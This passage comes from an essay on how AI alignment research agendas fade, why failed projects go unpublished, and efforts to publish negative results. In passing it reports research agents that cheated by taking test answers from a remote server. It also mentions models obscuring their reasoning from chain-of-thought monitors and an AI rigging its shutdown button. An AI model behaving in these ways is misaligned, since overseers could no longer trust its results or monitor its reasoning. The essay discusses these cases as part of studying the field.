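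Of the 13 agendas, three continued, six took another name or merged with other work, two ended with a stated reason, and two ended without one. No agenda's researchers gave a published negative result as their reason for stopping.

Anthropic's agenda on externalised reasoning shows that an agenda can seem to end and then return. The plan was to train models to write out their actual reasoning, so that people could check it and penalise anything dangerous. The 2024 edition listed no public output. A year later, Arb Research listed 17 outputs under chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The entry names 14 people and groups as examples, but neither of the two researchers Gavin had named in 2023. It also warns that monitoring fails if training pressure leads models to obscure their reasoning, which is a risk of penalising what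 they write. Other people had taken up the idea, with more caution about penalising dangerous reasoning.

Google DeepMind's agenda is easier to trace, because the surveys describe its theory of change in almost the same words every year. That theory is that people need help to supervise strong AI systems, the systems' explanations should match their real reasoning, and testers should search for failures that don't occur in normal use. Gavin filed this under the team's name in 2023, and by 2025 it was listed under "Debate". Geoffrey Irving, the only person named in the 2023 entry, had moved to the UK's AI safety institute and was still publishing on the subject.

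Several agendas could reasonably be classified differently. Conjecture is a company that hoped to make AI safer by having it imitate human reasoning. Its agenda shrank from an estimated 11 people in 2023 to between one and ten in 2024, and Arb Research knew of no public technical work on it in 2025. The survey still describes the agenda as active, so the table does not count it as an ending.

ACS's work on interacting language models is a doubtful case for the opposite reason. The group may have abandoned one project while continuing to work on the wider problem. The 2025 survey lists ACS under an entry on theory, alongside a companion entry on tools for testing groups of AI systems, which has an estimated 10 to 15 people.

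Superalignment is even harder to classify. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research as active, but put "the name" of the team in the Graveyard. A reader cited press reports that OpenAI had fully dissolved the team and asked whether the team itself was gone. One of the survey's contributors replied that relevant work seemed to continue under OpenAI's Alignment Science team and that the agenda was still being pursued elsewhere. The table counts Superalignment as ended with reasons because Jan Leike publicly complained about computing power and priorities. It would count as ended without reasons if the reasons had to be based on research results.

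If Conjecture's silence counts as an ending and Superalignment's reasons don't count, four of the 13 ended without an explanation. If those two are excluded and ACS's project merged into its other work, Levoso's is the only one. Even two clear cases out of 13 would be weak evidence about the field as a whole. If the 13 were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 4% to 42%.

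They are not a random sample, because the rule favours work that belonged to a particular team. Such work is more exposed to departures and reorganisations than a topic that many groups share. The rule also makes renaming look more common than it is. In 2025 the compilers organised agendas by type of solution instead of by the people leading them, so a heading with an organisation's name was likely to disappear even if its staff carried on.

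### Very large and very small topics

Most of these 13 agendas had too few people to count as research waves. The 2023 edition listed at least 20 full-time people for six topics, again excluding the section on laboratories. They were mechanistic interpretability, tests of what models can do, changing a model's internal activity to steer it, indirect ways to detect deception, Superalignment, and the routine training that makes models more helpful and less harmful. Five of them still had a recognisable entry in 2025, but two years is too short to show how most large waves end.

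An agenda can also keep its entry while leading researchers move to other work. Google DeepMind deprioritized sparse autoencoders in spring 2025, yet Arb Research listed 44 outputs for sparse coding in the twelve months to November, more than for any other agenda except attempts to make models misbehave. Papers take time to write, and other groups were still working on their own projects. Surveys of published work will therefore tend to show the end of a wave late.

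Very small agendas disappear faster. The 2023 edition lists 11 agendas with an estimated one or two people working on each, including two in the table above. By 2025, six of the 11 still had an entry or had joined a larger one. One of the six was Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which had grown from two people to three.

The other five had no clear successor in the 2025 list:

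- Levoso's project;
- the "sharp left turn" project;
- a formal account of the boundaries between agents and their surroundings;
- a formal definition of what it means for people to lose power;
- a method to stop an AI that makes predictions from influencing what it predicts.

The surveys record a post-mortem for only the "sharp left turn" project. For the others they give modest funding figures, such as $86,000 for Levoso and $33,200 for the work on predictions. A grant of that size may have run out. The researcher might also have finished the planned work, taken a job or found that the idea failed, and the surveys don't show which of these happened.

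Gavin guessed in 2023 that a couple of the listed agendas would still be around in 2028, after a complete turnover in the previous five years. Two years later, nine of the 13 agendas in the table survived in some form, so the turnover looks less complete than that, though three years remain. Comparing only the headings would greatly overstate the change.

### Grants and training programmes

Records of individual projects have an advantage over lists of agendas, because funders and training programmes know how many they started with. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a researcher who evaluates charitable projects, reviewed grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019. The fund supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including alignment research, and many of its grants go to individuals. Sempere relied largely on public information and sorted 23 grants by how they had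 turned out:

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Of the 17 with enough information to judge, six (35%) fell short of expectations. Another six had very little information. If all of those went well, 26% of the 23 grants fell short, and if all went badly, 52% did. The grants with very little information account for 36% of the money, so the gaps aren't limited to the smallest grants.

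These figures measure success against expectations, not whether results were positive. A researcher who shows convincingly that a method cannot work may have used a grant very well, while one who spends the year on preparation and never runs the experiment may receive a poor rating. Some of the grants were also for work other than alignment research, so the table gives only a rough idea of how often alignment projects disappoint.

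In 2024, MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, reported on a survey of alumni from its first four rounds. Seventy-two people replied, or 46% of the roughly 157 eligible, and 68% of respondents (about 49 people) had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post. The share among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from 31%, if nobody else had published, to 85%, if everyone else had. People who are still in the field and have work to report are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so 68% may well be too high.

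The MATS figure also counts people rather than projects, so someone who abandoned two projects and published a third counts as having published. *Methodology* refers readers to a list of outputs from the tenth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research projects. Calculating a publication rate from such a list also requires knowing how many projects the teams began.

Even a reliable publication rate would not show how many negative results researchers withhold. An unpublished project may have stopped before producing a result, or it may have results that are negative, still in draft, or positive but kept private. Suppose that 100 projects start and 60 lead to a publication, six of which report negative results. If 10 of the other 40 also found negative results, researchers withheld 10 of 16 negative results, or about 63%. If only two of the 40 did, researchers withheld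 2 of 8, or 25%. The publication rate is 60% in both cases, and an outsider could not tell them apart from the published work.

Sempere's categories and the MATS survey's publication figure don't tell these cases apart. Someone would have to ask the people behind the 40 unpublished projects what they found. The six grants with little public information and the 23 MATS respondents who had not published are evidence of missing publications, but not of 29 hidden failures.

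### How the records mislead

Private work can easily be mistaken for a silent ending. In 2023 Gavin listed ARC's theoretical agenda with "Nothing public" under its outputs for the year, although the group was developing a framework for predicting how neural networks behave. By the following year it had published on several parts of the problem, including how to estimate the probability of rare outputs. Treating a year without publications as an ending would have been a mistake in this case. Arb Research's checks with the people involved reduce this risk, but a count based on its survey will still tend to overcount silent endings.

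A collection of famous cases is biased in the opposite direction and will make explained endings seem more typical than they are. Large, well-known projects are more likely to leave an explanation, and people are more likely to look for one. The end of Superalignment drew press coverage and a public statement from one of its leaders, and readers of the 2024 survey argued about how to describe it, but nobody in that discussion mentioned Levoso's missing entry.

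An agenda can also be left out of a list by mistake. Steven Byrnes studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, hoping to build something similar into AI. Byrnes was the only person in that agenda's 2023 entry, and noticed that the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had left it out. Byrnes commented on the post with a link to an update on the work, and the compilers restored the entry. Without that comment, a later reader could have counted the agenda as a silent ending even though Byrnes was still working on it. Levoso's agenda may also have been left out by mistake. *Methodology* warns that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence about their relevance.

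The survey's compilers have also searched more thoroughly each year. The survey had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, which they attribute both to this and to the field's growth. A wider search finds more stray papers, and one paper is enough to keep an agenda off the list of those without public output. Some agendas may therefore look more active in the 2025 edition than they would have in 2023 with the same amount of work.

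More automation has brought new errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, reported that Arb Research had listed three of the company's outputs under titles that didn't exist, though the links led to real work. A critique in the same entry had an invented title and a placeholder for a link. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles and didn't know how many other entries had the same problem. These errors matter little for deciding whether AE Studio was active, but they are a reason to open the links before counting negative results by their titles in the survey.

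The estimates of staff numbers are too coarse to show most declines. For weak-to-strong generalisation, the estimate was 10 to 50 full-time people in the 2024 edition and 2 to 20 in the 2025 edition. The midpoint fell from 30 to 11, but the ranges overlap, so the actual number could have doubled from 10 to 20. These figures can't establish whether this wave has ended.

Incomplete recent data can also show a false decline. One reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* thought its curves for research organisations and staff were starting to level off. The author replied that the data stopped in September, so organisations founded later in 2025 were missing. Another reader thought the analysis had left out dozens of organisations that did at least some safety work.

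## Do newcomers repeat failures that were never recorded?

Levoso's agenda was in the 2023 survey and gone by 2025, and a newcomer who wants to take it up can't tell from the surveys whether the idea failed. If it did, the newcomer may spend months rediscovering that. People who worry about silent endings often have this kind of waste in mind. Their argument assumes that projects fail, the failures stay private, the ideas still look open to outsiders, and newcomers spend months on them. If any of these steps is rare, silence wastes little of newcomers' time.

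### Evidence for each step

Sempere's review of grants leaves little doubt that projects fail. The best evidence that failures stay private comes from medicine, where trial registers let outsiders count the studies that were never published. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US drug regulator. Of the 38 studies with positive results, 37 were published as positive. Of the 24 with negative results, three were published as negative and five with their results recast as positive.

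Alignment research has no such register. The nearest substitute is a survey of more than 11,000 researchers from all disciplines, which the publisher Springer Nature ran in late 2024. *What 11,000 researchers said about null results* reports that 68% of those who had obtained null results had shared them in some form. Springer Nature acknowledges that the survey may have attracted people who already cared about the subject, in which case the true figure is probably lower. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of participants in the longer follow-on phase of the MATS training programme published something, even if only code or a forum post, though the other quarter may not have had failures to report.

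MIRI's private research is the clearest example of work that outsiders can't tell has been abandoned. In *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a forum writer complains that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out.

The last step has the least support. *The benefits of sharing null results* reports that almost two thirds of respondents to the Springer Nature survey thought sharing null results prevents unnecessary duplication, but this is an opinion, not a count of duplicated projects. For alignment, the main source is John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*. Wentworth guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some way of training an AI to help align AI. More theoretical newcomers tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning or its cooperative version, as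 Wentworth once did.

Wentworth calls these figures tentative personal impressions. Even if they are right, they are weak evidence that newcomers repeat unrecorded failures, because the ideas are famous and people have discussed their problems in public for years. For example, Carey published failures of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2017. Newcomers who start with these ideas are missing or ignoring existing records.

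### How much work could this waste?

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 newcomers split evenly among 20 ideas, eight of which have already failed without any record. Each idea gets three newcomers, so 24 people repeat a failure. If each of them works for three months, six person-years go to ideas that somebody already knew did not work.

The even split is the least realistic assumption. If Wentworth is right, newcomers crowd onto a few ideas, and AI agents seem to do the same. Anthropic's research agents had to find ways to make models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 98% of the methods they proposed used one published technique. With crowding, the waste depends mostly on whether the popular idea is one of the failed ones:

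| How the 60 newcomers choose | Repeated projects | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly among all 20 ideas | 24 | 6 |
| 45 pick one idea that has failed; the rest spread evenly | about 51 | about 12.6 |
| 45 pick one idea that is still open; the rest spread evenly | about 6 | about 1.6 |

In this example, doubling the length of each project doubles the waste, and each additional failed idea adds three wasted projects if people choose evenly. The example also assumes that newcomers would have found a written record, believed it and picked something else. If only half would have, publishing all eight failures would save three person-years instead of six.

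### Two models of unpublished failure

Nissen and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a research community comes to accept a claim. Researchers test the claim again and again, and readers update their beliefs after each published result. The readers do not realise that negative results are less likely to reach them. Let α be the chance that a test of a false claim comes out positive, and β the chance that a test of a true claim comes out negative. Each published positive result then multiplies the readers' odds that the claim is true by

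(1 − β)/α

and each published negative result multiplies them by

β/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, a positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16, while a negative one divides them by only 4.75. In 1,000 tests of a false claim, about 50 come out positive and 950 negative. If all the positive results and 5% of the negative ones are published, readers see about 50 positive papers and 48 negative ones, and they become steadily more confident in the false claim.

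To find the break-even point, set the average change in the logarithm of the odds to zero. The share of negative results that must appear is

ρ = α · ln[(1 − β)/α] / ((1 − α) · ln[(1 − α)/β])

which is about 9% here. Less reliable tests raise it. With β = 0.4, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim was likely to win acceptance unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to appear as positive ones. Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't help below the break-even point, because each new paper tends to push readers the wrong way. If researchers also massage their data, so that a quarter of tests of false claims come out positive while readers assume one in 20, false claims can win acceptance even when every negative result appears.

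In the model, true claims were nearly always accepted. False claims were accepted much less often when negative results became easier to publish as confidence in a claim grew. Something similar may have happened with sparse autoencoders, since a negative result about them was more newsworthy once many people were using them.

The model supports the third step of the argument, because an idea with hidden failures can look even better than an untested one. It doesn't measure how much time newcomers waste. In the model, repeating tests is how the community catches its mistakes, as long as enough of the people who repeat a test publish their results.

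Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modelled the time firms waste when their rivals hide dead ends. Two firms start on a risky line of research, which is either valuable or a dead end. They can switch to a safe line with a smaller but certain prize, and on each line only the first firm to succeed is paid. Both firms can see when either one succeeds. But a firm that reaches a dead end keeps quiet and moves to the safe line, because it doesn't want its rival to follow and compete for the safe prize.

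In the 2013 version of the paper, Akcigit and Liu chose numbers for their model to resemble drug development. The firms in the model spent 14.9 years on risky research for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they shared what they knew. When one firm had found a dead end and the other carried on, the weaker firm wasted 9.6 months on average and the stronger one 11.4. A safe prize worth one dollar more than it cost to win was enough to make firms hide their dead ends. The total loss was 12% of the value the firms could have created together.

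Silence also made firms give up too early. A firm that has found nothing itself, and has heard nothing from its rival after t months, should put the chance that the risky line is good at

μ(t) = μ₀ / (1 + (1 − μ₀) · λ · t)

where μ₀ is the chance at the start and λ is the rate at which the rival gets results. In the drug example μ₀ is 17% and λ is 0.065 a month, so after 36 months of silence the chance is about 6%. The weaker firm then leaves, although its rival may simply not have found anything yet. A newcomer could make the same mistake about alignment research, by assuming that a laboratory's long silence means an idea has failed and avoiding one that is still good. People who worry about repetition rarely mention this cost.

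The firms start at the same time and profit from each other's wasted effort, whereas newcomers to alignment arrive later and most alignment researchers would presumably like them to succeed. Karl and colleagues cite another model, by Bobtcheff and others, in which competing researchers themselves prefer to publish negative results as long as the winner doesn't take everything. Someone who unknowingly repeats a dead end loses just as many months whatever the reason it went unreported, but the figures of 14.9 and 11 years are for a hypothetical drug industry.

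### Cases in alignment research

No published case appears to show an alignment project failing privately and a newcomer later repeating it because there was no record. There are only anecdotes, mostly about published work that people had not read or warnings they decided to ignore.

The closest case is *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), by a researcher who spent part of 2025 on sabbatical learning about AI safety. One project was about how language models memorise facts. Google DeepMind had already put considerable effort into the question, and Neel Nanda told the researcher it was "cursed". The researcher tried anyway, training small models to memorise random true-or-false facts. The models stored about two bits per parameter, which the researcher later learned was a standard result in machine learning.

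A written record would probably not have prevented the repeat, since a personal warning from a leading expert did not. The repeat also produced a partial explanation of the difficulty. The models relied on coincidences in the random facts, so there may be no meaningful mechanism to find.

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a LessWrong post, led to a sharper argument about earlier work. The problem is to design an AI that stops when people press a button, doesn't try to influence whether they press it, and builds any further AIs to behave the same way. The proposal combines two subagents, each with a veto. One acts as though nobody will press the button and the other as though somebody will.

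A commenter asked whether the proposers knew that Holtman had published a solution in 2019. The person defending the proposal hadn't seen it before and, after about an hour with the paper, judged that it basically did not work because the agent would build successors that resist shutdown. The commenter answered that Holtman had a simulation in which the agent does not do this, and called it wasteful to start again as if nobody had made progress since MIRI's 2015 paper. The defender thought Holtman's mathematics made problems harder to see, and did not want to spend a day or two simplifying it. Holtman's paper was already public, and the two disagreed about whether it was a failure.

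In the same discussion, a recorded failure proved useful. Another commenter recalled that MIRI had considered an agent that is certain nobody will press the button. Such an agent might rig the button to go off whenever things go badly, and then conclude that things cannot go badly. Because MIRI had described this problem, the commenter could ask whether the new proposal shared it. The reply explained how the proposal avoids it. The debate researchers' account of hidden flaws gave later theorists a similar test.

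Stephen Casper complains more broadly in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023) that safety researchers have reinvented or renamed work from elsewhere in machine learning. For example, what they call superposition overlaps with what others had studied as "entanglement" since 2012. Casper had often heard safety researchers advise junior colleagues to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

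Most of Casper's examples are repeated discoveries, which waste time but don't lead anyone into approaches that fail. One comes closer to a repeated failure. To explain a neural network mechanistically, a researcher has to write something like a program that matches what the network does. Computer scientists who work on generating programs automatically have long known that their methods don't scale to large problems, and their textbooks explain why. One commenter found the comparison plausible but thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word.

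Experienced teams also miss existing work. While following up on its injury classifier, Redwood Research was stuck for a few weeks on what turned out to be a standard problem in the literature, an adviser to the work later acknowledged. Redwood had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting.

These cases suggest that unread records are a bigger problem than missing ones, but the sample is biased. A newcomer repeating an unrecorded failure is hard to spot, because the newcomer has to find out about the earlier attempt and someone has to write about it. If the newcomer also fails and doesn't report it, there is no record of either attempt.

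Teams can also duplicate each other because they work at the same time. Karl and colleagues give the example of GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks that separate groups developed in parallel. Neither group could have read about the other's work before starting. In the invented example above, 36 newcomers work on the 12 ideas that are still open, again three to an idea. If one attempt per idea were enough, 24 of those projects would be redundant too, and a perfect record of past failures would not prevent any of them. To prevent them, people would have to announce what they were about to try.

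### When is a failed idea worth repeating?

How much a failure should discourage others depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed if the idea was good. Call this chance s, and let p be the chance that the idea works, as judged before the attempt. If a bad idea never appears to work, the chance that the idea works after one failed attempt is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If an idea has p = 30% and the team would have detected success 80% of the time, its failure lowers the chance to 0.06/0.76, or about 8%. If the team would have detected success only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 0.24/0.94, or about 26%, so people learn very little from the failure. It would take about seven independent failures of the second kind to match one of the first. But newcomers' failures may not be independent. A commenter on the sabbatical researcher's post observed that people entering the field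 tend to make the same mistakes at first.

By the same numbers, stronger teams should do the repeating. After one weak failure, a strong attempt has about a 20% chance of success, while another equally weak one has about a 5% chance (0.26 × 0.2). A record that says only "we tried this and it failed" could therefore do harm by deterring a team that would have done the work properly. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, which sketches a registry for planned experiments, Scher makes the related point that a past failure is close to no evidence if you don't think the researchers were competent.

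Ideas can also work better as tools improve. Filtering out suspicious labels did little for EleutherAI, but a more elaborate version worked for AI agents two years later. The idea Wentworth found most common among newcomers, getting AI to help with alignment, has been more successful still. By August 2026 Anthropic's agents could reduce ten well-understood kinds of misbehaviour in small models, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic also caught agents cheating by taking test answers from a remote server, so Wentworth's doubts still have some merit. But a newcomer who dropped the idea on Wentworth's advice would have missed a productive line of research.

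Some people who replied to Wentworth had seen this danger. One objected that "train an AI to help" is a whole research topic, so it makes little sense to call it a bad idea. Another feared that beginners would get used to hearing that an idea "won't work because of Y" when someone needed to notice that Y was wrong. Wentworth answered that a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice, and that people often have good evidence against an idea long before anyone formally tests it. His answer is reasonable when the objection is general, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss a method over one poor result.

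Repeating a failure can also be good training. The sabbatical researcher started the projects mainly to learn, and later joined MATS. The researcher titled the next batch *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025), replacing "failed" with "minor" because readers had objected to the harsher word. Three months on a dead end may be worthwhile for a newcomer who learns to run experiments, though the newcomer could learn the same skills on an open question and might also discover something.

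### Who hears about failures in person?

Much of what researchers know about failed ideas probably spreads by word of mouth. Casper describes the safety interpretability community as working in relatively few places and closely connected by personal relationships. Members of such a community can ask a colleague whether anyone has tried an idea. Even a short conversation can help. One person who replied to Wentworth had abandoned some bad ideas after a discussion at a conference.

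Mentors can also teach newcomers to see for themselves why a plan won't work, so that they don't need a record of someone else's failure. Wentworth ran a training programme in which participants looked for holes in their own plans, and guesses that it saved the median participant about three of the roughly five years it otherwise takes to get from a first idea to plausibly useful work. Both figures are impressions.

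People who work alone have fewer of these chances. The sabbatical researcher tried to join other projects but ran into scheduling conflicts, and members of their own online group were mostly interested in making games. Of the participants in the extended MATS programme, 33% were doing independent research some months later, but they at least had former mentors to ask. Someone who never got into such a programme, or who came from another field, may know nobody in alignment and would gain the most from a written record.

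Wentworth describes another way this knowledge can be lost. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two newcomers who each receive a short grant or a place on a training programme. One spends a few months trying to get AI systems to reveal what they know, and the other works on debate. Wentworth argues that the field tends to favour people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things. Someone who spends months learning why a problem is hard may therefore leave with little to show for it, and take what they learned with them.

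AI agents don't hear what researchers pass on by word of mouth either, unless someone puts it in their instructions. In the study of ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents mostly settled on methods that the published literature already favoured. Their results did not improve when Anthropic started them from the experienced researchers' ideas. Lacking a mentor seems to have hurt the agents little in that study, but they had benchmark scores to show whether a method was working, and a newcomer choosing a three-month project often has no comparable feedback.

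## Why do failures go unwritten, and what has been tried to change that?

People who could record failed ideas for newcomers have little reason to do so, because they bear the burden and strangers get most of the benefit. This leads to the file drawer problem, in which studies with negative or null results stay unpublished, distorting the literature. Social scientists have measured this problem far more carefully than anyone in alignment has, and in 2026 a group of economists reported a randomised test of some remedies.

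### Most null results never reach a journal

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) drew on a complete list of the studies researchers had run, which most research on this problem lacks. It traced 221 survey experiments from TESS, an American programme that runs researchers' experiments on representative samples of adults. Expert reviewers had approved every proposal, and the programme required samples large enough to detect an effect, so weak design is unlikely to explain the missing papers.

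About 22% of the experiments gave null results, and authors never wrote up 65% of those. Comparing null results with strong ones, which supported all or most of the authors' hypotheses, shows where the null results disappeared:

| Result | Authors wrote it up | Published, if written up | Published overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | about 95% | about 63% | about 60% |
| Null | 35% | about 57% | 20% |

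Once authors had written a paper, the strength of its result made no significant difference to whether journals published it. If authors had written up 95% of their null results and journals had still published 57% of those papers, about 54% of all null results would have been published instead of 20%. That estimate is probably too high, because authors presumably wrote up the null results they thought most publishable.

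Franco and colleagues also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had found nothing and written no paper. Fifteen gave up because they believed null results had no chance of publication, even if they found the results interesting. Nine turned to other projects. Two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

The fifteen pessimists may have been right about journals. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 articles from more than 150 political science journals. Among articles that rely on statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in the abstract, while over 90% highlighted significant ones. If researchers had obtained equal numbers of each, a significant finding would have been at least 45 times as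 likely to be published. Their model gives a figure of roughly 10 to 100 times, depending on its assumptions. Published articles can't show how much of this filtering researchers do themselves before submitting.

In a 2022 survey of scientists in France, 75% were willing to publish the null results they had produced, but only 12.5% had managed to. In a larger international survey, Springer Nature asked researchers what had held them back. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports that 21% worried their peers would think less of them, 16% felt embarrassed or like a failure, and 13% feared for their careers. *The benefits of sharing null results* reports that 72% of those who went ahead had a positive outcome, such as a new hypothesis or method, while 20% had concerns, mainly about their reputation or career.

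These figures may not apply to alignment. A survey experiment ends when the data arrive, but an alignment project can stop before anyone has a result, as the attempts by Kwa's team at MIRI did. That should leave even more failures unwritten. On the other hand, a forum post takes much less work than a political science article and doesn't need an editor's approval.

### Can conferences reward negative results?

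In machine learning, a researcher can spend months carefully retesting other people's methods or can propose a new method and have a much better chance of publication. Karl and colleagues think this explains why so few people do the retesting. They make eight recommendations, some of which conferences and teachers had already tried:

| Recommendation | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Create workshops, special issues and conference tracks for negative results | Several workshops; a one-off special issue in 2011 |
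| Encourage authors to describe failed attempts in ordinary papers | An influential 2018 paper by Redmon and Farhadi |
| Ask competition winners what they tried that did not work | The iWildCam competition in 2022 |
| Teach students about failures | Courses that introduce newer networks through the faults of older ones |
| Pay for replications and publish them | None given |
| Open individual subfields to negative results | A workshop on language processing |
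| Change the review process, for example by judging the plan before the results | A NeurIPS workshop on registering plans in advance, which did not catch on |
| Judge negative results by surprise, depth of analysis and usable code | Existing guidelines, in more abstract terms |

Karl and colleagues don't want conferences to give extra credit for a section on failures, because authors might invent some. Their suggestion about ordinary papers would take little effort, and some evidence from economics supports it. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of the reported results in a sample of registered economics trials were null. This figure isn't comparable with the 2% in political science, because Briggs and colleagues counted what abstracts emphasise, while the economists counted individual hypotheses, an average of 16 per trial. Null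 results apparently get published much more easily as supporting material than as the main finding.

Venues dedicated to negative results have had mixed success. The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshops at NeurIPS collect unexpected negative results, and the 2023 edition focused on large general-purpose models. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP was still inviting papers in 2026. It accepts arguments for why a method should not work, evidence that a common way of scoring models is misleading, and cases where a system does what its developers tried to train it not to do. But an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had seen little activity for years when Karl and colleagues wrote about it. *Behind the scenes with genomics researchers* quotes a scientist who had helped edit a journal of negative findings, which closed within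 two years because it received too few submissions.

Franco and colleagues' figures would lead us to expect an empty journal, since most authors stop before they submit anything. Prestige also seems to matter. An interviewee in *Barriers to and facilitators of interventions to counter publication bias*, a study of medical research, remarked that nobody takes a negative result to a grant-making body. Workshop papers have the same weakness, since they often count for little in job applications.

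NeurIPS 2026 asked authors to label each main-track paper as one of five contribution types, including "Negative Results", for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result (*A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*). Reviewers use the same form for every type but receive separate guidelines on how to apply the criteria. This does part of what Karl and colleagues asked for, at a conference that hiring committees respect.

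The category suits a narrow kind of failure. NeurIPS warns that the bar for significance and originality is high, and it cites two older papers as models. One proved that a risk score generally cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. The other showed that the usual explanations of why models perform well on new data do not work for neural networks. Both overturned a widely held belief. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113-dataset test of sparse autoencoders might qualify, because the method was popular. EleutherAI's unsuccessful additions to weak-to-strong training probably would not, because few people had expected them to work.

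Authors also can't change the label after submission, and the "General" type carries no such warning. Someone whose paper could fit either type may choose "General" and report the failure in the middle of it. NeurIPS does let authors make a rejected paper public on its reviewing site, where it stays marked as rejected.

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that large conferences have no editorial board to withdraw a flawed paper and no regular way to attach a correction. Critics therefore use blogs and social media, where few later readers look. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned baseline, but decided that a paper about it would earn no credit and described the finding only on Twitter. When the journal *Distill* published a critique of a famous paper,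 the critique received 2% as many citations as the original.

One example from Schaeffer and colleagues matters for alignment. Developers can improve a model's answers by generating several and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. A 2020 OpenAI paper gave a formula for how far this moves the model from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence, and several studies of over-optimised reward models used it. The formula turned out to give a loose upper bound, not an exact value. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether the correct figure would change those studies' conclusions.

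In the proposed track, authors could challenge other people's papers or their own, and reviewers would hear from the researchers whose work was criticised. Critics would have much longer than the few weeks reviewers get, which matters because deep flaws take time to find. The proposal rests largely on anecdotes, as its authors admit. The track would also not cover ideas that failed before anyone published a claim about them, since there would be no paper to refute.

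### A journal for alignment research

Many researchers with a null result don't know where to send it. In the Springer Nature survey, this was true of 52% of those who thought sharing null results was important but had not tried to share their own. Only 15% of all respondents could think of a journal that encourages such papers.

Alignment researchers may soon have a journal for work that needs closer checking than a blog post receives but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for example because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. MacKinlay and Riedel announced the Alignment Journal in *Experimental Infrastructure for Foundational Alignment Research*. By early September 2026 it had eight senior editors and a year of philanthropic funding. It was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

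The journal says negative results are within its scope and that it would like more of them. It lists impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. Including this last category is unusual and valuable, because a theorist who spends a year failing to define a concept rarely has anything to present at a conference. MIRI's former researchers could in principle submit such work.

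But every paper must make a claim that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors will normally decline, without review, papers on training methods judged mainly by performance, and papers on interpretability findings that make no formal claim about what the findings establish. Farquhar and colleagues' proof that contrast-consistent search can settle on any yes-or-no feature would fit these rules well. DeepMind's failed probes and EleutherAI's blog notes probably would not, because they report how specific methods performed on specific models. Such experiments are the most likely to go unpublished, since a team can run dozens of them in a month.

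The journal's managing editors have considered this problem only briefly. When a reader asked whether the journal would accept experiments based on their design, before anyone knew the results, one editor called that a low priority. The editor argued that conceptual work is less prone to publication bias than experimental psychology or economics, and that checking plans in advance would be like preregistering a numerical mathematics paper. The editor also asked to hear from anyone who thought the alignment literature had a serious bias. When another commenter asked about replications, the reply was that the journal does not yet plan to support them.

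The editor's argument holds for a proof, which readers can check regardless of what the author hoped to find, but it is weaker for failed theories. If a theorist tries five definitions and publishes only the one that works, the next theorist may try the other four again.

The journal's reviewing plans could help negative results more than its scope does. *An alignment journal features and policies* proposes paying most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. Under one suggested scale, a reviewer gets a base fee of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the report is excellent. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week the report arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract". An excellent report on a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with an abstract, would earn 2 × ($100 + $400) + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

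The reviewer abstract is a public guide to an accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. When a paper reports a failed experiment, newcomers could learn from the abstract whether an expert thinks the idea is bad or the attempt was poor, which the authors may be badly placed to judge. The organisers tried both payments and abstracts on a smaller scale for a 2025 conference, at a cost of about $850 a paper. They were pleased with the abstracts and saw little conflict over them, but had not yet surveyed the reviewers about the payments.

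### Would a registry of experiments be worth building?

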